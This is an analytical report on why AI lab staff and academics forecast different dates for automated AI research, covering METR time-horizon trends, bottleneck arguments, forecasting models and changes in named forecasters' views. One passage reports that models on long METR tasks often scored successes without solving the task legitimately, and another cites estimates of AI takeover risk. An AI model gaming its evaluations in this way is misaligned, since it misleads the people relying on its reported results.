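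Ridicule could still affect forecasts by discouraging people from thinking about automated AI research at all. Unlike lab staff, a researcher whose colleagues never discuss it may answer a survey based on a vague sense that it must be far away. That answer would be sincere, but the researcher might change it after thinking about the question for an afternoon.

Academics also remember decades of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Fear of similar embarrassment can make academics sceptical, but the failures also justify scepticism. If people in a field have repeatedly and wrongly predicted human-level AI within twenty years, their next such prediction deserves less trust.

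How someone responds to new evidence can help show whether their view rests on evidence or incentives. A researcher who is sceptical because of past failures should become less so as AI succeeds at more of the work. Surveyed researchers have done this to some extent, since the dates they forecast became much earlier between 2022 and 2023. Both academics and lab staff are reasoning from real experience, but the failed promises academics remember were mostly about much older kinds of AI, and the failed objections lab staff remember cover only a few years.

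### Anonymous and costly statements

Incentives can best explain public statements that commit a lab leader to very little, such as goals and claims about what "could" happen. OpenAI's 2028 goal helps the company recruit and raise money, and missing it would not mean the company had made a false forecast. Readers can reasonably treat such dates as the early end of the range the speaker considers plausible.

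Commercial exaggeration doesn't explain why lab researchers remained optimistic when speaking anonymously, or why Coxon gave up equity probably worth millions of dollars to warn about self-improving AI. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments are also hard to explain if the company is only pretending to expect rapid progress. But Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers, so the spending is better evidence that it expects demand for AI than that it expects automated research by any particular date.

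The possibility that incentives shape what insiders sincerely believe is harder to rule out, because insiders would then give the same forecasts anonymously or under a lawyer's review. They might even keep those beliefs after resigning, if they formed them during years at a lab. But this can't easily explain why some people who never worked at a lab also expect automated AI research within a few years. Even if incentives of every kind had made OpenAI's date ten years too early, the corrected date would be 2038, still at least nine years before the date that surveyed researchers gave in 2023 for automating their own occupation.

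## Extrapolating trends and reasoning from bottlenecks

Two forecasters with the same evidence and nothing to gain can predict very different dates for automated AI research. One may extend a measured trend until it crosses a threshold, while the other may list what AI research needs and ask which part will hold up the rest. Extending the trend usually gives the earlier date, so if lab staff do this while academics look for bottlenecks, their forecasts could differ by decades.

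### From a time horizon to a date

The trend people extrapolate most often is METR's time horizon. In May 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was about 3.1 hours. Suppose AI could automate AI research once that figure reached 40 hours, a working week. That would take log₂(40 ÷ 3.1), or about 3.7, doublings. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 40 hours in 15 months, in August 2027. At one every seven months, it would take 26 months, until July 2028.

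In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 197 days, or six and a half months, for the whole record and 131 days for the part since 2023.

METR's November chart update shows an even faster rate. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably the horizon at a 50% success rate, which METR quotes most often. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate, it rose from 3.1 hours in May to about 10 hours in November, and would reach 40 hours around June 2027.

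A newer measurement changes the date only if it is above or below the earlier trend line. If METR found that the 80% horizon was 20 hours in November, one doubling would remain and the date would be March 2027. A horizon of 5 hours would leave three doublings and move the date to October 2027.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the doublings will continue and that an AI with a 40-hour horizon can automate AI research. The second assumption already looks doubtful because, by November's figures, models complete week-long tasks perhaps half the time, yet people still direct the research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn and, though uncertain, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

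Forecasters who use this method have chosen much longer thresholds. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo had thought this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered the estimate to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The table counts a working year as 2,000 hours and starts from a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026.

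| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Date, doubling every four months | Date, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |

Each doubling may also take less time than the one before. If the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year in 25 months instead of 37. It would also become infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Lifland and colleagues consider it one of the method's main weaknesses that people who disagree about the shape of the curve can get vastly different dates from the same data.

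None of these choices produces a date like 2050. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would double about forty times by then, to tasks that would take a person more than a billion years. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2050 must therefore think that the trend will slow down a lot, or that no time horizon is long enough to automate AI research, and a more precise estimate of the doubling time won't settle that disagreement.

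The measured trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it after allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that large would move the projected date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate.

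The larger problem is that success on METR's tasks may not carry over to a lab's everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI and Google data on the companies' internal tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if OpenAI's internal horizon grows as fast as METR's, it will reach any given length about 20 months later, which is a fairly short delay. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and if that continues, the delay will grow.

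METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Forecasters may have to extrapolate from increasingly imprecise measurements just as the trend nears the thresholds they care about.

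### The AI Futures Project's models

Forecasters can extend other curves in the same way, including revenue, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) discusses. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, about the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight but points out that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

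By August 2026 its forecasters preferred to extrapolate the trend in coding uplift. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If an engineer's uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, 3 and then 5, the remainder doubles three times, from 0.5 to 1, 2 and then 4. The forecast date is when the extrapolated uplift reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder.

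The project's November update uses several models, each to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. It starts from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past.

| Model | How it works | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
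| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | Assumes each point on a capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Extends the share of R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes AI can keep accelerating its own progress without extra chips | Some time in 2027 |
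| Self-reported uplift | Extends staff's own estimates exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes feedback. In its simulations, AI that speeds up research soon produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The straight line for research taste leaves out this feedback. The filtered model also tends to start higher. In its typical simulation, AI's research taste already matches a median researcher's in September 2026.

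The models' dates also depend on when the speed-up began. For uplift per point of capability, Lifland and colleagues get December 2027 if they trust what staff reported about earlier uplift. They get July if they assume that AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened within twelve months, which implies faster growth. Similarly, the filtered model's date moves later when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that leaves less growth between May and November to extrapolate.

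The six models aren't independent, so it is weaker evidence that their dates fall within about a year and a half of one another. Several rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3. None of the six makes much allowance for obstacles that haven't shown up in the data yet. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

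Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically. Cotra gives a simple extrapolation in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Someone who reasons from bottlenecks starts with the work AI can't yet do. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 90 hours of the work by a factor of 100. That work now takes 0.9 hours, but the other 10 hours don't change, so the project takes 10.9 hours and is about 9 times as fast. If AI speeds up only 50 hours of the work by the same factor, the project takes 50.5 hours and is about twice as fast.

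The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Even if s is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 10 when AI speeds up 90% of the work and 2 when it speeds up half.

Speeding up some of a researcher's tasks speeds up their work as a whole by less. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times faster. If such tasks fill half of a researcher's week and the newer model doesn't help with the rest, the researcher gets through the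 week's work only about 1.3 times faster.

The usual reply is that p, the share of the work AI speeds up, keeps rising. When p goes from 90% to 99%, the maximum overall speedup goes from 10x to 100x. People may also rearrange the work so that less of it depends on the slow part. The formula applies to a single moment, so it can't be used to predict how long any bottleneck will last.

Toner and colleagues describe another possibility, the "expanding pie". As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't do. Research could then speed up enormously and still need people at every stage. p might stay near 90% for years, even though AI had taken over everything that originally counted as AI research.

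### Computing power for experiments

Lab researchers themselves seem to mention computing power more than any other bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had automated their whole company. In this scenario, each employee had 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, which made 900 times the labour, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

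The researchers estimated how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take several years. Dividing the normal time by the estimated time gives the speed-up.

| Researcher | Normal period | Time with 900 times the labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
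| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Nobody came close to 900. Most said experiments take time to run no matter how many people are waiting, and one said there was already a backlog. They disagreed mostly about how much more a larger and more careful workforce could learn from the same chips. Researcher 3 thought allocating chips and staff better could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while Researcher 5 expected a gain of 5%.

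Small experiments are the most obvious way around the compute shortage, because they use little compute and are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on small models could have wrongly rejected it.

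The interviews give no date for automated AI research because their scenario began after AI research had been automated. They are more useful for judging what would follow. The interviewers found all five participants through their own professional networks and describe them as most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

### Can labour replace computing power?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. If it is between 0 and 1, they help, but only up to a limit. If it is 1 or above, there is no limit. Cotra's square-root model, in which discovery depends equally on labour and experimental computing power, has an elasticity of 1.

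The table shows how much faster a lab would make discoveries with more labour and the same chips. It gives the two inputs equal weight, which is a simplifying assumption.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 |

The estimated speedups are fairly close together with ten times the labour, but with 900 times the labour they range from no change to 240 times faster. A lab can therefore learn little about full automation from today's modest uplift unless it can measure the elasticity precisely.

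These figures are for discoveries in algorithms. If training compute supplies the other half of progress and keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the rate of discovery makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and multiplying it by 30 makes overall progress 15.5 times as fast. The five interviewees' estimates, from 1.5 to 20, cover roughly this range. In effect, they disagreed about whether the elasticity is nearer to 0.5 or 1.

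METR's assessment of Anthropic is recent evidence against the lowest elasticities. Davidson argues that the company's progress roughly doubled although its computing power didn't start growing faster, so extra labour must have helped. He thinks this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. The table partly supports his argument. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI labour could never make overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast, and Lifland and colleagues think the speed-up has already reached 1.7 times. But a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, would be consistent with an elasticity of 0.5.

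Davidson still thinks that computing power could become a bottleneck later, and considers this the most plausible version of the sceptical view. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers couldn't discover them without more chips. He moved his forecast for fully automated AI research much earlier, but became only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, which he wrote "could go either way". He expects full automation to double or triple the pace of progress even without an explosion.

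### Data, research taste and checking results

Models may also need data that doesn't exist yet. Toner and colleagues use the term "last-mile data" for examples of how people actually do a particular job. An AI may need many such examples before it can do the job well. Frontier labs are unusually well placed to collect them for AI research, because their staff produce records of that work every day. AI can also help make the data. A lab employee at the Georgetown workshop was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

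Hospitals, factories and law firms don't readily share their records with AI labs, and tests in robotics or biology take time to run in the physical world. Someone who takes these bottlenecks seriously could therefore forecast an early date for a Superhuman AI Researcher and a late one for AGI.

Research taste is a more serious obstacle inside a lab. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations. METR's own researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America. On an open-ended research task in June, Claude Mythos 5 focused on the wrong measures of success and the wrong information. These results cast some doubt on the AI Futures Model's typical simulation, in which AI matches a median researcher's taste by September 2026. If the simulation assumes too much taste at the start, the model's date of February 2027 is too early.

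A lab short of chips can't easily make up for AI's poor research taste by running more experiments, so how long poor taste matters depends mostly on how quickly it improves.

Somebody also has to check the results. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week producing results and 10 hours checking them. If AI makes producing them 100 times faster but checking takes just as long, the same work takes 10.3 hours, and the researcher is about four times as productive. Further gains then have to come from faster or fewer checks.

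Skipping the checks would be risky. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had not solved the task legitimately. AI can do some of the checking, but a lab would first need to know how far to trust it.

### Asking forecasters about acceleration

The 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute was about what would happen if AI became good at AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029.

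METR defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power, on algorithms that need half as much of it for the same result, has four times the effective compute. For progress to count as a threefold acceleration, effective compute had to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

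The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement about acceleration was therefore about how good AI would become at research. Results on day-long research tasks would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected AI to do very well on those by 2027.

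Even if AI could beat people at month-long projects, both the experts and the superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely. Some may have expected bottlenecks, and others may have thought there was too little time left. If a panel agreed that AI could *replace* human researchers, the experts considered the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

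Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the effects on the rest of the world. The study asked about four extreme events, such as energy use doubling or halving worldwide within a year. The median superforecaster gave each less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close this gap. Many superforecasters expected physical obstacles or human intervention to limit the effects of even very capable AI.

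Eighteen people are too few for precise percentages, and on some questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Participants also seem to have interpreted some concepts differently, so how the medians moved is more informative than their exact values.

### Who reasons in which way

If this difference in method explained the gap between insiders and surveyed researchers, lab staff should mostly extrapolate trends and academics should mostly reason from bottlenecks. Interviews by Field and colleagues offer some support for this, since the academics more often saw large obstacles, while most of the lab researchers saw a clear path through incremental improvements.

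But the most elaborate extrapolations come from people outside the labs, including Cotra and the AI Futures Project. Lab researchers can also reason from bottlenecks, as Forethought's five interviewees did at length. The interviewers specifically asked what would stop a project from going faster, so the answers are weak evidence of how these researchers would forecast unprompted. OpenAI wrote, without being asked, that the tasks hardest to automate were becoming the main bottlenecks in its own research.

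Many forecasters use both methods. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which presumably covers much more than AI research, and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. A forecaster could reach similar numbers by combining the two methods. For example, they might give a 40% chance that current trends will continue, in which case full automation has a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 and is almost certain by 2035. In the other 60% of cases, bottlenecks slow progress, and full automation has a one-in-six chance of arriving by 2040. The result is a 20% chance before 2029 and a median of 2040.

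Changing the 40% to 70% would bring this forecaster's median forward to the early 2030s without changing how they reason about trends or bottlenecks. Insiders and academics may likewise give different weights to arguments that both have heard. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have asked forecasters in both groups how they arrived at their dates.

### Whether new evidence could settle it

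Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence may not resolve the dispute before AI research is fully automated. At the Georgetown workshop, people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence.

In their example of the optimists' defence, an AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence. An optimist replies that the model just needs better software and will catch up quickly once it gets it. The sceptics have a similar defence when AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. They can say that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and score, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next bottleneck sooner.

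The workshop divided research work into four levels: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a lab's strategy. AI can't fully automate research until it can do the work at the top level, and there may be little evidence about the upper levels until shortly before that happens. The workshop's participants knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or setting strategy. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from each level to the next, although the last step could be much harder than the earlier ones.

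The workshop may have been slightly too pessimistic. In METR's pilot, the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when they assumed that AI would succeed at month-long research. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson changed his mind about the date and treated the report as evidence against the strongest bottleneck views. Mowshowitz likewise concluded from the report that no one had yet observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. But a bottleneck that begins only when AI does most of the research would not be visible yet.

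Two observations would be harder to explain away. If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work as AI took over the old ones, that would support the expanding pie view. If a lab gave most of its experimental computing power to projects that AI had designed, its leaders would have to trust AI's research taste. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking both, but the labs hold the records and publish such information only when they choose to.

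## Disagreement and changes of mind among lab staff and former staff

Current and former lab staff disagree by more than a decade. In November 2026 a researcher at Google DeepMind gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, while a former OpenAI researcher thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. Some staff and former staff have also changed their dates over the years, in both directions. These changes help test explanations for insiders' early forecasts, because someone who joins or leaves a lab gains or loses private information, optimistic colleagues and usually a financial stake at a known time.

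### Forecasts by current and former staff

Lab leaders have given many of the early dates. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but called for a more precise definition of the event and other predictions that people could check sooner. Jared Kaplan told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that people would have to decide, sometime between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Jakub Pachocki has called automating scientific discovery one of OpenAI's main priorities, and as chief scientist he is presumably responsible for meeting the company's March 2028 goal.

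Several well-known former staff have given later dates. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A month later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a range of 5 to 20 years for AI that learns as well as a person does. He gave that range even though he had by then founded a company to build superintelligence and so had a commercial reason to name an early date. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. Karpathy and Sutskever spoke a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and either may have changed his estimate since.

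Ege Erdil, a DeepMind researcher, discussed his forecast with Kokotajlo and Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within three years such self-improvement will produce about ten years of progress in six months, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029.

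Paul Christiano's forecast is just as early. He led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), later ran safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He had called the risk high over the next three years in a lecture in Toronto a week earlier (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

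Christiano's scenario depends on automated AI research, though he gave no separate figure for it. He expects AI to take over more and more of AI development, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of the work. He therefore probably puts the chance of automated AI research within a year at one in three at least.

| Who | Connection to a lab | When | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
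| Anthropic under Amodei | Current | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 |
| OpenAI, with Pachocki as chief scientist | Current | 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | Goal of March 2028 |
| Karpathy | Formerly OpenAI | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| Sutskever | Formerly OpenAI | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years away |
| Kaplan | Anthropic co-founder | December 2025 | People must decide whether to let AI train its successors | 2027 to 2030 |
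| Christiano | Formerly OpenAI staff, now on its foundation's board | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | One in three within a year |
| Erdil | Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

Each row of the table concerns a somewhat different event. Erdil's date, for example, is for full automation, which covers far more than AI research, so the thirteen-year gap between his date and Kokotajlo's exaggerates their disagreement. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed much more than he had thought they would.

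These people are also unrepresentative of lab staff. They are famous, senior or unusually interested in forecasting, and podcast hosts have little reason to invite an engineer without strong opinions. But less prominent staff also disagree with one another. One lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, beyond which it was impossible to see. The same researcher thought perhaps five more doublings of the time horizon would bring AI to 40-hour tasks. Another objected to the "all or nothing view" and expected the change to be much more gradual. A third saw no clear limit to self-improvement except possibly data.

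If a lab's private information settled the question, people at the same lab should give similar dates. Google DeepMind offers one weak comparison. Hassabis said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away, while Erdil doubts that AI will set off runaway progress in the next three years. Both could be right, because Erdil's doubts are mostly about how much progress AI research would bring once AI does it. No lab has private data on that, since none has fully handed its research over to AI. Hassabis may also see results that Erdil doesn't.

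Anthropic's staff also disagreed with one another when METR asked how much of the company's speed-up came from AI, although they were using the same models. Even with private information, such estimates apparently still depend a good deal on judgement.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and an intelligence explosion follows in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it as a concrete scenario and said they were "highly uncertain" about it, but many readers took the title as a prediction. When the project published a new model that winter, the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that the project had postponed the date.

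AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says some of these articles wrongly compared the old most likely year with the new median. The two can be years apart even in a single forecast. If a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 17% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

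The dates had still moved later, though by less than the headlines suggested. The project's post lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
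| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough. In 2018, for instance, he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the project later guessed from this that his median was about 2070.

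Kokotajlo and Lifland changed direction in April 2026. They and their colleagues moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, which would put them at roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. Their dates for an Automated Coder, which could replace a lab's software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizon, and both forecasters now thought the horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed.

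They also gave a little weight to lab researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than they did, and who were "doubling down" in private as well as in public. This is second-hand, but it is some evidence that these researchers weren't exaggerating for an audience. The project's reasoning was that if nobody at the labs expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that date. Some people there did expect one by then, so their optimism should count a little, but only a little, because many other researchers expected it later.

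By August, Kokotajlo, an outside forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. For this forecast, he estimated that AI made engineers at the labs twice as fast at coding, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for one unusually good model, implied that the gain in speed (the multiple minus 1) was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had the impression that growth was slower.

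Going from 2 to 20 takes about 4.2 doublings, so using a doubling time of five months rather than three and a half moves this simple calculation from about November 2027 to May 2028. Kokotajlo had the insiders' figures, but he moved his date half a year later because he did not fully believe them.

Within a week of METR publishing its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and his colleagues all named 2027 as the likely year for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and called the report their biggest reason. In their August models, the acceleration they now inferred from the report had less than a 4% chance of happening.

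### Before and after working at a lab

Most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came before he worked at OpenAI. His median for AGI was 2070 in 2018, 2029 when he joined in 2022, and 2027 by that December. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him about a year after he published a forecast of the next five years that turned out remarkably well. His case is one example of the selection effect, because the lab recruited someone who already expected AGI within the decade.

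His median fell by another two years, to 2027, either around the time he joined or in his first months there. It isn't clear which, because the project's post gives both early and late 2022 for his arrival. Private information could explain the change, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and would not release it until the following March. But OpenAI had also just released ChatGPT, and many outsiders moved their dates earlier after seeing it.

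Kokotajlo left in 2024. His median forecast stayed at 2027 until January 2025, then moved later by about three and a half years over the next twelve months. One might expect this shift if private information had kept his forecast early and he no longer received any, but he gave other reasons for the first revision. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI might score well on benchmarks long before it could do real work. He thought he was open to the argument partly because gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had slowed.

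Lifland is a useful comparison for Kokotajlo because he had no lab job to leave. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median shifted later by about three and a half years and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half. Kokotajlo's shift was no larger, so leaving OpenAI probably wasn't its main cause. However, the two worked together and shared a model, so they may have been persuading each other.

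Losing a few months' lead time also can't explain so large a drift, and people who leave a lab still remember what they saw there. Losing optimistic colleagues or a financial stake could have a bigger effect, but neither would explain why Lifland changed his mind.

During Kokotajlo's two years at OpenAI, Lifland's forecast changed more than Kokotajlo's did. Lifland's median went from 2050 in July 2022 to 2035 in mid-2024. He attributes this to faster AI progress than he had expected, particularly GPT-4, and to spending a lot of time around people with earlier forecasts. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's opinions because he thought those who go into AI safety are selected for expecting AGI soon. His and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Most of that convergence came from Lifland, the outsider, moving towards Kokotajlo,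 the insider, first because of public evidence and then partly through conversation.

Other former staff don't follow a single pattern. The four whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on whether there was a clear path to automating AI research. One, who had left a frontier lab, still worried that the first organisation to automate its research could gain permanent control over the future of AI. Among former OpenAI staff, Christiano and Kokotajlo take 2027 very seriously, while Sutskever's range in 2025 ran to 2045. Christiano's case suggests that leaving a lab doesn't reliably move people's forecasts later, since he takes the possibility of superintelligence within a year seriously despite having spent years outside OpenAI before joining its foundation's board.

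Four interviews and a handful of famous people are too few to rule out that leaving a lab modestly changes a person's forecast. Some people may leave because they are sceptical, and others because they expect automation soon and are frightened by it. These departures would tend to cancel out in an average, and both kinds would hide any effect of leaving itself.

### The revisions of November 2026

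Patel had been one of the better-known sceptics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

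Almost all the evidence he cites is public. He relies on METR's report and on figures the labs published in September, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. He was also struck by models' progress in mathematics, from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

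One objection is that proving a given theorem is different from deciding what is worth proving. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas a lab mostly wants to know whether a new training method works. On this view, AI that could work through a long list of ideas would be enormously valuable to a lab. People who think research taste is the bottleneck would presumably answer that somebody still has to choose which ideas to test.

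Christiano cited much the same evidence for his change of view: hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and METR's finding. His board seat may also give him private information, but his public argument doesn't depend on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described a very similar future in 2016, apart from the timing.

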